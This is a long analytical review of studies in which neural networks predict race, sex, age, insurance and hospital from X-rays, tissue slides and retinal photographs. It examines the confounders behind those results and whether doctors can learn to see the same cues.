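The signal for race is spread widely but unevenly across the image. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that a ninth of the image was mostly enough for nearly the same performance as the whole. That is fair for the top row, which covers the shoulders, collarbones and tops of the lungs, but somewhat overstated for the other two rows.

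The signal for race is also stronger outside the lungs than inside them. In the preprint, a network scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the original X-rays, 0.85 to 0.87 with the lungs blacked out, and 0.68 to 0.74 with everything else blacked out. Part of each drop may have occurred because the network was not trained on blacked-out images. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* describes a similar pattern in MRI scans of the heart. Networks predicted race very accurately from a single image, even after the researchers removed the heart, but did worse on images cropped tightly around the heart. Heat maps highlighted fat under the skin, which BMI does not capture, and image artefacts, which are marks that the scanning process creates.

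Shrinking the X-rays lowered the scores less than one would expect. Networks in the preprint scored at least 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, about 0.78 at 32 by 32, and 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 by 4. A 4-by-4 image is sixteen grey squares, with no visible ribs, heart or lungs. The little information left must come from the broad pattern of light and dark, which depends on the patient's build and on how the technician took the X-ray.

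### Frequency filters

The team used frequency filters to compare broad shapes with fine texture. Any digital image is a sum of striped patterns, and a pattern's frequency is the number of times it cycles from light to dark and back across the picture. Low-frequency patterns carry large shapes, such as the outline of the chest, and high-frequency patterns carry sharp edges and grain. On an X-ray 224 pixels wide, five cycles give stripes about 22 pixels wide, and a hundred cycles give stripes about one pixel wide.

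The Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern an image contains. For an image with *N* by *N* pixels and brightness *f*(*x*, *y*), it is

*F*(*u*, *v*) = Σ*ₓ* Σ*ᵧ* *f*(*x*, *y*) e^(−2πi(*ux* + *vy*)/*N*),

where *u* is the number of cycles across the image and *v* the number down it. The size of *F*(*u*, *v*) is the strength of that pattern, and its angle gives the position of the stripes. If one plots these values on a grid with *u* = *v* = 0 at the centre, low frequencies lie near the middle and high ones further out. A low-pass filter sets everything outside a central circle to zero, and a high-pass filter sets everything inside it to zero. Reversing the transform then gives an ordinary picture again, either blurred or reduced to edges and grain.

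The researchers trained and tested new networks on filtered X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. With the low-pass filter, performance dropped substantially only at a circle diameter of about ten, when the pictures were badly blurred. With the high-pass filter, performance stayed high up to a diameter of 100, at which point the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

Other filters kept or removed a ring of frequencies between two circles. In the preprint, the AUROC for White patients was 0.86 with only the ring from 10 to 25, 0.87 with only the ring from 50 to 75, and 0.75 with only the ring from 125 to 150. The AUROC was still 0.82 when the filter removed everything from 10 to 150, compared with 0.91 when it removed very little.

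The networks could still have used anatomy in the high-pass filtered images. Removing low frequencies takes away most of the contrast that people need, but the edges of ribs and organs remain as very small differences in brightness, which a network can amplify by increasing its weights. The high frequencies may also contain traces of the equipment, because fine grain depends on the radiation dose and on the software that sharpens the image.

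All of these removal experiments work well for a cue in one place, such as a corner marker. But if the same information is present in several regions and at several frequencies, removing any one of them changes little, so the experiment cannot show what the information is.

### Grey levels, other illnesses and camera position

Later studies have found some partial causes. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each of 298,827 chest X-rays to the percentage of its pixels that had each shade of grey, discarding all information about where the pixels were. A neural network predicted race from these percentages with an AUROC of 0.69, and a method that combines many small decision trees reached 0.77.

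Gichoya and colleagues had found no usable signal (0.50) in average pixel values for different tissues, so the information about race seems to be in the distribution of greys, not the average. Bone, fat, the X-ray tube's voltage, the exposure and the scanner's processing software all affect that distribution, so the result doesn't explain how the information gets there.

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) examined how confounders affect the prediction of traits such as sex and race from ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained networks on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested them at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, where the AUROC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart scored even lower for race, at 0.54 to 0.60.

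The researchers then built training sets in which race was linked to sex or age to varying degrees. With an 80 percent link to sex, for example, 80 percent of the White patients were men and 80 percent of the others were women. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on the link. With a 100 percent link to sex, predicting race and predicting sex are the same task, and the network scored about as well on race as on sex.

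The experiment shows that a confounder can produce a high score for race, but its links to race were far stronger than those in real hospitals. If a network detects sex perfectly and uses nothing else, its AUROC for race is ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2, where *a* and *b* are the shares of men in the two racial groups. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5 percent of White patients and 54.1 percent of Black patients were men, which gives 0.52, so sex alone can't have mattered much there.

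Illness is a better explanation. In the Cedars-Sinai data, 41 percent of the studies of Black patients and 25 percent of those of White patients were of people diagnosed with chronic kidney disease, and rates of high blood pressure, diabetes and heart failure also differed. A simple formula using only the patients' diagnoses predicted whether they were White with an AUROC of 0.62. Networks given a single view of the heart scored 0.55 to 0.63 on the same task, and combining all four views raised this to 0.71. Differences in health could therefore account for nearly all of the single-view result at that hospital. They can't account for the score of about 0.97 on chest X-rays, and Duffy and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to other kinds of image.

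The way technicians take chest X-rays is another partial cause. In the standard view, the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. Patients too ill to stand are usually X-rayed in bed, with the beam passing from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays, the view helps predict race. Gichoya and colleagues thought this unlikely because MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert patients were X-rayed in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

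That presumption now looks wrong. William Lotter reported in *Nature Communications* in 2024 that acquisition settings influence models' recognition of race. Citing his work, *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes view position as a major contributor. Lotter also found that correcting for acquisition factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a model to miss illness more often in some groups than in others. Some of the unequal error therefore comes from how hospitals take and process X-rays, and developers can correct for that without removing every trace of race from the image.

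Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, looked for differences that a radiologist could put into words. Their system compares two sets of X-rays, proposes descriptions of how they differ and ranks the descriptions by how well they separate the sets. The team trained a network to predict race, which it did with about 75 percent accuracy across three groups. They then selected the X-rays that the network labelled White or Asian with more than 95 percent confidence. Several of the top differences involved medical devices. For instance, the White set had more implanted ports for giving drugs and more breathing tubes at a particular height. Seven of the top ten descriptions for the Asian set emphasised normal findings, compared with none for the White set.

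Shen and colleagues conclude that "non-biological confounders" largely drive the prediction of race, which goes further than their evidence. Their system describes how two sets of images differ, but the network predicting race may have relied on something else. The system also uses the vocabulary of radiology reports, so it would be unlikely to propose a faint difference in texture or brightness. On a test with known answers, its top description was right 47 percent of the time. Devices alone can't explain much, because Gichoya and colleagues reached only 0.61 when they predicted race from 14 labels, including one for support devices.

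### A much weaker result from Michigan

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues at the University of Michigan had already tried to predict race from the chest X-rays of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. Their AUROC was only 0.66, and even the top of its confidence interval (0.54 to 0.79) was far below 0.97.

Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method was responsible. They say the Michigan team first trained its network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted only the final layers on its own patients, and that differences between the two sets of labels may have hurt performance. They could not check this because they had no access to the Michigan X-rays. The explanation is possible, but the Michigan networks scored 0.96 for sex and 0.90 or more for age and BMI, so the method worked for other attributes.

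The small sample is probably part of the reason, since a network needs more examples to learn a faint, scattered signal than an obvious one. The choice of patients may also matter. Everyone in the Michigan study was seriously ill with the same condition in one hospital, so severity, care and camera position were likely to differ less by race.

Jabbour and colleagues also applied histogram equalisation, which reassigns the greys in each image so that all shades are about equally common. This removes most of the grey-level information that Burns and colleagues later found useful. However, Sutariya and Petersen found that a milder, local form of equalisation did not reduce the race information in a disease model. Nobody has taken X-rays from 1,296 similar patients in MIMIC-CXR, processed them the way Jabbour and colleagues did, and checked whether the AUROC falls to 0.66.

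### Why many weak causes can look like none

The abstract of the 2022 study states that race detection "is not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates", but the discussion section says more cautiously that a combination of features could be partly responsible. Some arithmetic shows why the cautious version is right.

Suppose a network has several independent cues to race, each of which follows a normal distribution with equal spread in two groups of patients. If the group averages on cue *i* are *dᵢ* standard deviations apart, the best combination of cues separates the groups by *d*, where

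*d*² = *d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *dₙ*².

An AUROC of 0.97 requires *d*² ≈ 7.1. A cue with an AUROC of 0.60 has *d*² ≈ 0.13, so about 55 such cues together would reach 0.97. Each cue would be nearly useless when tested alone, and removing any one would leave the combined AUROC at 0.97. Gichoya and colleagues observed something very close to this.

By the same formula, age, sex, disease and body build, at 0.65, supply about 4 percent of the necessary *d*², and grey-level counts, at 0.77, supply about 16 percent. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the true cues surely overlap and the figures come from different patients. They suggest that most of the signal in chest X-rays still has no measured explanation. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* also says that the explanation is unknown, and that it may involve severity of disease and general health.

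These experiments don't show that inherited differences between races explain this gap. A physical difference in an X-ray need not be inherited. Kidney disease, obesity and untreated high blood pressure all change the body, and their rates depend heavily on income, diet, work and access to doctors. The networks learned from self-reported race, so a high AUROC could reflect inherited differences, the effects of how people live, or both. Inherited traits may contribute, since average build and bone density can vary with ancestry, and none of these experiments rules that out.

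External validation doesn't rule out confounding, because all the collections in the 2022 study came from the United States. If Black patients across the country reach hospital later in an illness, or have more bedside X-rays, a network can learn that pattern in Boston and find it again in Atlanta. X-raying the same patients in different positions and on different machines would be more informative. Any change in a patient's predicted race would then have to come from the equipment or technique, because the patient's body would be the same.

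## Insurance, scanners, hospitals and tissue slides

Networks can also predict who pays for a patient's care, which machine took the image and which hospital prepared the tissue slide. Most of these facts are not part of the patient's anatomy, so the unexplained signal that gives networks a high AUROC for race need not come from anatomy either.

### Insurance type from normal chest X-rays

In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish publicly from privately insured patients. The best network scored an AUROC of about 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. The team trained and tested the networks within each collection, so neither figure comes from external validation.

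Insurance is a rough guide to income in the United States, where the public programme Medicaid covers people with low incomes. Medicare, the other large public programme, covers nearly everyone from the age of 65, so a network could score well on a mixed-age sample just by recognising older people. The team therefore kept only patients under 65, according to the study's 2025 preprint. They also limited the sample to frontal X-rays labelled "no finding" and without medical devices, which left 36,255 images from MIMIC-CXR and 6,261 from CheXpert.

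The researchers checked whether the networks were simply detecting age, race and sex. In the preprint, the best of five standard methods predicted insurance from those three labels with an AUROC of only 0.59. By the formula for combining independent cues, that is about a fifth of the signal needed for 0.70. The true share may be larger, because the team sorted patients into three age bands and three racial groups, and an X-ray can reveal age more precisely.

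The test within one racial group is more convincing, and it shows that networks do not rely mainly on race to predict insurance type. Black patients were less likely than White patients to have private insurance (27 percent compared with 44 percent in the MIMIC-CXR training set), so a network could use race as a stand-in for insurance. But a network trained and tested only on White patients from MIMIC-CXR still scored 0.695, compared with 0.701 for everyone. On CheXpert, the same restriction lowered the score from 0.683 to 0.654, which could easily be chance with 298 test images.

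To locate the signal, the team divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained new networks with some squares blacked out. The network design used for this test scored 0.668 on whole images, 0.651 to 0.667 with any one square missing, and 0.592 to 0.638 with only one square left. The upper and middle chest carried somewhat more information than the bottom. Race prediction showed much the same pattern. The pattern is equally hard to interpret here, because bone, fat and muscle extend across the whole picture, and so do the grain and contrast that a scanner produces.

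The published abstract suggests that the networks detect traces of "clinical environments, equipment differences, or care pathways". The preprint's discussion instead says that the remaining signal probably comes from physiology shaped by stress, nutrition and other illness. Its main argument is that the networks did best on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single hospital, so differences between hospitals can't be the whole explanation. That is true, but MIMIC-CXR also supplied almost six times as many training images, and scanners can differ within one hospital.

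Two features of the sample also allow other explanations. People under 65 generally qualify for Medicare through a long-term disability or a serious illness such as kidney failure, so the "public" group includes people who are in it because they are ill. A "no finding" label does not rule out such illnesses. The sample also mixed standing and bedside X-rays. Comparing Medicaid patients with privately insured ones, using X-rays taken in one view on one machine, would remove both problems.

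### Scanners and departments

X-rays from a single hospital can differ a great deal. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell which department of Mount Sinai had taken a portable chest X-ray, and it was right on all 5,805 test images from inpatient wards and all 449 from the emergency department. The researchers found out why only afterwards, when they looked through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed.

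An attribute that a model can recognise perfectly may still be nearly useless for diagnosis. Among these portable X-rays, pneumonia was more common in those from the wards than in those from the emergency department (41.1 against 32.8 percent), but more than nine in ten came from the wards. Ranking the X-rays by department alone would therefore predict pneumonia with an AUROC of only about 0.51. Ranking by hospital gave 0.861 in the same study's pooled data.

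Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, examined many such attributes at once. They trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai to predict 20 variables: fracture, five facts about the patient and 14 about the hospital's procedures. All 20 were predictable better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for scanner model, 0.98 for scanner brand, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. (The team reduced each variable to two options, so the 1.00 is for telling the two most common scanner models apart.)

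Some of the 14 procedural variables, such as which radiologist read the X-ray and how long the reading took, were determined only after the technician took the image. They could not have affected it, so the models must have predicted them indirectly, perhaps from the scanner, the department or how ill the patient looked. A model can therefore recover an attribute that had no effect on the image.

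Badgeley and colleagues then tested how much the fracture predictions depended on these variables. They built four test sets, each containing all 207 test images with a fracture and about as many without one, and chose the images without a fracture differently for each set. The more closely these resembled the fracture images, the less a model could gain from anything except the fracture.

| How the team chose patients without a fracture | AUROC for fracture |
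|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other procedures | 0.52 |

The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than guessing. Matching on age and sex alone, as many studies do, would not have revealed the problem. The procedural variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, which was better than the image alone, and adding the image did not improve on that.

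The design of this model made it unusually dependent on such cues. The team used a network trained on everyday photographs and did not retrain all of it on X-rays. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, then reduced the 2,048 numbers the network produced for it to the ten combinations that varied most between images. Scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A thin fracture line changes few pixels, so this procedure would tend to discard it and keep information about the scanner. The training set also had only 572 images with a fracture.

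A second model, built by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, shows that the dependence is avoidable. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched patients. It first located the hip joint, then analyzed that region at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It was also trained on about twice as many images, and a much higher proportion of them showed fractures. Badgeley's team had fewer recorded variables to match on in Adelaide, which made the test easier to pass, but a model that relied mainly on such cues would be unlikely to score 0.99.

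A model's hidden use of patient facts can also mislead the doctor who reads its score. If the score already reflects the patient's age and recent fall, a doctor who adjusts it for them counts the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treated the image score and the patient's details as independent. The formula scored 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that learned from both together, a small loss that the doctor would have no way of noticing.

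### Beer, refried beans and knees

Hill and colleagues (2024) at Dartmouth showed how easily people can mistake a respectable AUROC for evidence of biology that isn't there. They used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running US study whose participants had also answered questions about their diet. There were more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that fairly simple networks predicted whether people ate refried beans (AUROC 0.63) and drank beer (AUROC 0.73).

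The score for beer is higher than the best score for insurance type. Nobody concludes that beer changes the knee in some way radiologists have overlooked, and the insurance result is the same kind of evidence. According to NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* (2024), the networks predicted beer through race, sex, the city where the technician took the X-ray and the model of the machine. These all vary with diet. Some of them, such as sex, do show in the anatomy of a knee, so the prediction relied partly on biology even though beer itself was not visible in the X-ray.

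When the team removed differences between manufacturers or clinics, the networks learned other patterns. Hill explains in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that blocking one cue makes a network pick up another it had not used. If a network can still predict an attribute after researchers control for two or three likely confounders, that is therefore weak evidence that the remaining signal is biological.

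Networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. In a passage that Health Imaging quotes, Hill and colleagues write that this "merely establishes potential", because a network trained for another task would not necessarily learn to detect the year.

### The hospital's signature on a tissue slide

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue on glass. A laboratory preserves the tissue by freezing it or soaking it in formalin, then slices and stains it. The stain haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then makes a digital image. Laboratories differ at every step, for example in how long they leave the stain on and how strongly they compress the image file.

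The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US archive with more than 20,000 digital slides, collected tissue from many hospitals. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify which hospital had sent a slide. Within each of six types of cancer, the average AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998. Predicting the hospital from patients' clinical details alone gave an average of only 0.623, so differences between patients explain little of that result.

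Software that adjusts all slides to a common colour scheme did not remove the signature. The AUROC stayed above 0.85 with every method tested, because the methods correct average colour but hardly affect texture. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) studied 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions in the same archive. Features from a network trained only on images of everyday objects identified the institution with 70 percent accuracy, and those from a network trained to classify cancers did so with more than 86 percent accuracy. Differences in cancer type may have helped the second network, if institutions sent different kinds.

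Howard and colleagues then measured how much the signature inflates other results. In the usual test, researchers divide patients into three parts at random, train on two and test on the third, so every hospital can appear in both the training and test data. The team compared this with a split that kept each hospital within one part, so a network could gain nothing from memorising a hospital's staining.

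| Predicting genetic ancestry from | Usual split | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Squamous lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Bowel cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |

Ancestry here is a category derived from the patient's genes, not self-reported race. In breast and squamous lung cancer, the networks appeared able to predict it only on slides from hospitals they had seen in training. The bowel-cancer networks kept most of their predictive ability on slides from new hospitals, so they had probably learned something that several hospitals share, although fewer hospitals contributed those slides and the team could not always divide them evenly.

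Of 56 features that were predictable with the usual split, 20, including several gene mutations and some survival outcomes, were no longer detectable when the training and test slides came from different hospitals. Features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade, mostly remained detectable. Splitting by hospital is therefore a useful check, but it does not prove that every lost signal came from staining, since a real biological link present at only some hospitals would disappear too.

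### The Mount Sinai slide study

Howard's team recommended further work on slides that a single centre had stained and scanned. Chen, Verma and colleagues did this in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (November 2026), collecting 1,302,440 slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, which stains and scans its routine slides centrally. The slides covered 25 organs and included normal and inflamed tissue as well as tumours.

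A digital slide is far too large to feed into a network whole, so the researchers cut each one into small tiles. A pathology foundation model turned each tile into an embedding of 384 numbers. A second, smaller network learned how much weight to give each tile and combined up to 100,000 of them into one prediction per case (one biopsy or operation). The researchers trained this second network separately for each organ and attribute, but did not train it to predict sex for six organs, including the breast and prostate, where nearly all patients are of one sex.

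Sex was the easiest attribute to predict, with an AUROC of 0.828 averaged over organs. The AUROC was 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for self-reported race. These two figures are also averages over categories, because the team scored each of six age groups against the other five and each of five racial categories against the other four. Among the racial categories, Black patients were the easiest to identify (0.753), and the result for the mixed category "Other" was close to chance (0.538). The 0.662 is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.97 for chest X-rays, which came from three categories.

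Results varied widely by organ. Sex was most predictable from the stomach (0.970), age group from the breast (0.882) and race from the skin (0.793), while all three were least predictable from the pancreas. Small samples generally scored lower, and the team had 43,135 stomach cases but only 925 pancreas cases, so the scores don't reliably show which organs differ most between men and women or between racial groups. Sample size doesn't explain all of the variation, though, since sex reached 0.931 in the thyroid with 3,322 cases.

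The study's controls are harder to follow than its headline figures, and they differ in how much they show.

| Training and testing | Sex | Age group | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 0.822 | 0.726 | 0.644 |
| Ordinary training, comparing only similar diagnoses | about 0.82 | about 0.71 | about 0.65 |
| Training in small mixed sets | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.607 |
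| Training in small mixed sets with similar diagnoses | 0.697 | 0.653 | 0.594 |

Showing the network equal numbers from each group barely changed the results. That is reassuring but not very informative, because AUROC does not depend directly on group size. Balancing the numbers also leaves every other difference between the groups in place, including any difference in which diseases Black and White patients have.

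To control for diagnosis, the team used a language model to extract the diagnosis from each pathology report, then grouped each organ's diagnoses into clusters of similar text. In the breast, for example, women aged 20 to 34 made up 30.3 percent of the cluster for fibroadenoma, a benign lump, but 10.2 percent of all cases, so a network could use fibroadenoma as a sign of youth. When the researchers compared only patients within the same cluster, the average AUROC fell by 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex.

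Diagnosis, at least as these clusters capture it, explains little of the signal in most organs. Lymph nodes are a partial exception, with the AUROC for sex falling from 0.960 to 0.927. The clusters there were strongly linked to sex, presumably because nodes removed for breast cancer come mostly from women.

For the bottom two rows of the table, the team trained on small sets with one case from each group, drawn either from all patients or from within one diagnosis cluster. For sex, the average was 0.822 with ordinary balancing, 0.702 with sets drawn from all patients, and 0.697 with sets drawn from within one diagnosis cluster. Nearly all of the drop from 0.822 to 0.697 came from the new way of training and only 0.005 from the diagnosis control, so comparing those two scores alone would overstate how much diagnosis explains.

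The new method also showed the network far fewer cases. Under the study's rules, one pass through the bowel data used about 24,000 cases with ordinary balancing and about 2,000 with the small sets. With the small sets, the AUROC for sex in the bowel fell from 0.962 to 0.727, and adding the diagnosis control left it at 0.728. The scores in the bottom row, including the three highlighted in the abstract (0.865 for sex in the stomach, 0.816 for age in the breast and 0.728 for race in the skin), are therefore better read as results of a weaker training method than as what remains after removing disease.

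Disease could still matter more than these controls suggest. The researchers sorted 67,104 stomach specimens into only ten clusters, so patients in the same cluster can differ in severity, treatment and the exact part of the stomach sampled. They acknowledge this and also say they did not locate the features that carry the signal.

For the three highlighted results, the researchers used a language model to search the literature for possible explanations. Pigment in the outer layer of the skin is an obvious candidate to explain the race result, and an earlier study by the same group had pointed to that layer. But sun exposure and the part of the body sampled also affect skin, and doctors biopsy psoriasis at different rates in different racial groups. In the breast, the milk-producing lobules shrink with age, though childbearing also affects them. For the stomach, the search found sex differences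 in cancer types and in the response to *Helicobacter* infection, neither of which obviously accounts for an AUROC of 0.970.

Central staining and scanning removes much of the signature that Howard and colleagues found, but perhaps not all of it. Preservation begins at the hospital where the tissue is removed, and stains, scanners and the mix of patients change over the years. Chen, Verma and colleagues did not hold out a particular hospital or period for testing. For age, they also split the data by case rather than by patient, so the same person's tissue could appear in both training and testing.

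### What a hospital archive can settle

A larger archive makes an AUROC more precise but does not help explain it. Quadrupling the number of patients roughly halves the random error but leaves the effect of a confounder unchanged. The Mount Sinai result for predicting sex from stomach slides is certainly not due to chance, but it could come from the stomach lining, the choice of patients for biopsy or the handling of the tissue, and another million slides of the same kind would not show which.

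Researchers can rule out a particular cause if the archive recorded it. Badgeley and colleagues could match patients on scanner and department because Mount Sinai kept those details, and they noted in 2019 that the largest public collections of medical images lacked them. Matching also requires that different groups of patients were scanned on the same machines. If one group always goes through one machine and another group through a second, no statistical method can separate the effects of the patients from those of the machines.

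Pathology has an advantage here because laboratories keep the original tissue for years. A laboratory could cut fresh slices from stored samples, stain men's and women's tissue in the same batch and scan it all on one machine. If the AUROC for predicting sex stayed about the same, differences in staining and scanning could not explain it. Testing whether the result came from how the tissue was originally preserved or who was biopsied would still require a new study, in which researchers decide in advance which patients to sample, from where, and how to handle the tissue.

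## Whether people can learn to see what the model sees

Papers on these networks often describe an attribute as invisible to doctors, but few of them tested any doctors, and doctors can see some attributes. Radiologists can tell a patient's sex from many adult chest X-rays because breast tissue casts a shadow, and they can roughly estimate age from the bones and the aorta. Networks do both more precisely. *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex* reports an AUROC above 0.99 for sex and an average age error of 2.1 years in healthy adults.

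### What happens when doctors try

Ieki, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based age estimation from chest X-rays indicates cardiovascular prognosis*, asked four physicians and three radiologists to estimate age from 245 Japanese chest X-rays. The doctors could first study labelled X-rays from the network's American training set. Their individual estimates had an average correlation of 0.48 with true age. Averaging all seven estimates for each X-ray raised the correlation to 0.70, with an average error of 10.06 years. The network's estimates had a correlation of 0.92 and an average error of 4.95 years.

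Since averaging the doctors' age estimates helped so much, a good part of each doctor's error came from inconsistency rather than a lack of visible signs. The network's heat maps also highlighted the top of the chest, the collarbones and the shoulders, where doctors already know ageing shows.

The gap is smaller when doctors have a precise rule to follow. In *Radiological age assessment based on clavicle ossification in CT*, an expert used an established method for judging age from how far the collarbone has hardened. On the same 50 scans, the expert's average error was 1.97 years and a network's was 1.44 years.

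Sex is much harder to judge from a hand. In *Beyond Human Perception*, Yune, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a network that identified sex correctly in 95.9 percent of 1,531 hand X-rays from people aged 5 to 70. They then gave two radiologists 50 X-rays that the network had classified correctly with full confidence. One radiologist got 58 percent right and the other 46 percent.

Both radiologists next studied at least 70 other X-rays, labelled by sex and overlaid with the network's heat maps. They found no consistent pattern, and on a second test they scored 58 and 42 percent. The second radiologist gave the same answer on both tests for 76 percent of the images, so was apparently following a wrong rule consistently. The test was small, with two readers and 50 images, but it suggests that showing people where a network responds does not teach them what to look for.

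The evidence that radiologists cannot identify race from medical images is weaker than the published claims suggest. Gichoya and colleagues describe a widely held but "tacit" belief among radiologists that the task is almost impossible. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* states that radiologists "perform randomly" at it, but gives no score, number of readers or number of images. Radiologists who have never practised the task could plausibly perform at chance, but neither publication reports a measurement to support this.

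### Teaching ophthalmologists to recognise sex

The best test of whether people can learn such a task is *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), by Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues in Vancouver. They used a neural network to find sex differences in the retina, then taught those differences to people. They worked in four phases and used new photographs for each round of testing.

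The team retrained a network, originally trained on everyday photographs, to predict sex, using 4,746 retinal photographs for training and testing. They excluded diseased eyes so that the network could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex, and flipped photographs of right eyes to look like left eyes. The network's AUROC was 0.66 on test photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on those from Vancouver General Hospital. A network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

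Heat maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. The researchers also used software to alter photographs until the network classified them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their discs became sharper. The team used these pictures to form 14 measurable predictions, such as that men would have a larger disc, a darker area around it and more vessel branches.

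In the exploration stage, the team tested all 14 on 100 new photographs. The paper reports that nine showed a significant difference, but its results table shows ten. The team did not retest the tenth, vessel coverage of the macula.

**Verification.** Five of the nine differences held up in another 400 photographs, after a correction for testing several at once. Compared with women's retinas, men's had:

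- a greater total length of vessels
- more nodes, the points where vessels branch or end
- more vessel branches
- more of the upper outer quarter of the retina covered by vessels
- a darker area around the optic disc

Four of the five reflect the same general fact, that the vessels are more prominent in men. The differences are also small. Men averaged 349 nodes and women 333, with a standard deviation of about 55 in each group. The gap was 0.98 standard deviations in the exploration photographs and 0.30 in the verification set. Shrinkage like this is normal when researchers select the largest differences from a small sample, which is why the second dataset was necessary.

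The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible because the team predicted the directions in advance. But with two-sided tests, vessel length and the coverage of the upper outer quarter would have narrowly missed the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The team then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one man's retina and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists chose correctly 51.6 percent of the time and the others 52.0 percent. Neither result differed significantly from chance.

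Training took about 15 minutes. Participants watched a short presentation on the new features, then practised on 50 pairs, seeing the right answer after each. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9 percent, an improvement of 14.3 percentage points. The other participants did about as well, scoring 66.2 percent.

The result shows that people can learn to recognise sex from the retina to some extent. It does not show that the five features were responsible, because no comparison group practised with feedback but without the presentation. If the five features were independent, someone who used only them, and used them perfectly, would get about 65 percent of pairs right, by the formula for combining cues. The features overlap heavily, so the true limit is probably lower. The participants may have picked up other cues during practice, or the test pairs may have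 differed more clearly than the verification photographs.

Delavari and colleagues suggest that their participants may have learned everything the network had learned, since people and network performed about equally well. This explanation fits the network's score of 0.66 on the public photographs better than its score of 0.73 on the hospital's. The team also never tested whether the network relied on the five features.

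### Measuring the retina by hand

Other researchers started from anatomy that eye doctors already measure. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) describe their earlier formula for judging sex in young adults, which combined vessel angles, the position and shape of the optic disc, and the colour around it. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 on 112 eyes. That corresponds to only about 71 percent correct, though Delavari and colleagues cite the 0.78 as an accuracy. Delavari and colleagues object that the group tested some 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. One of the group's findings has independent support. Women's retinas were greener and bluer around the disc in Japan, and brighter in the same area in Vancouver.

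The 2023 study followed 109 Japanese schoolchildren for three years and took 54 measurements from each photograph. The AUROC for sex was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. The rise coincides with the start of puberty, which supports a biological explanation. But the individual figures are rough, since an earlier analysis of 119 eyes from the same school year gave 0.63 at age 8.5.

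At age 11.5, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and even for those five, the boys' and girls' values overlapped a great deal. Including the measurements without a significant difference improved the prediction. Yamashita and colleagues argue from this that deep networks also succeed by adding up many small differences, which ophthalmologists missed because they looked at only a few features at a time.

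Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) started with a network instead in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a published reply to Yamashita's original paper. Their network identified sex correctly in 82.9 percent of UK Biobank photographs. They covered one small area of a photograph at a time with a grey square and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the score in 80 percent of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half.

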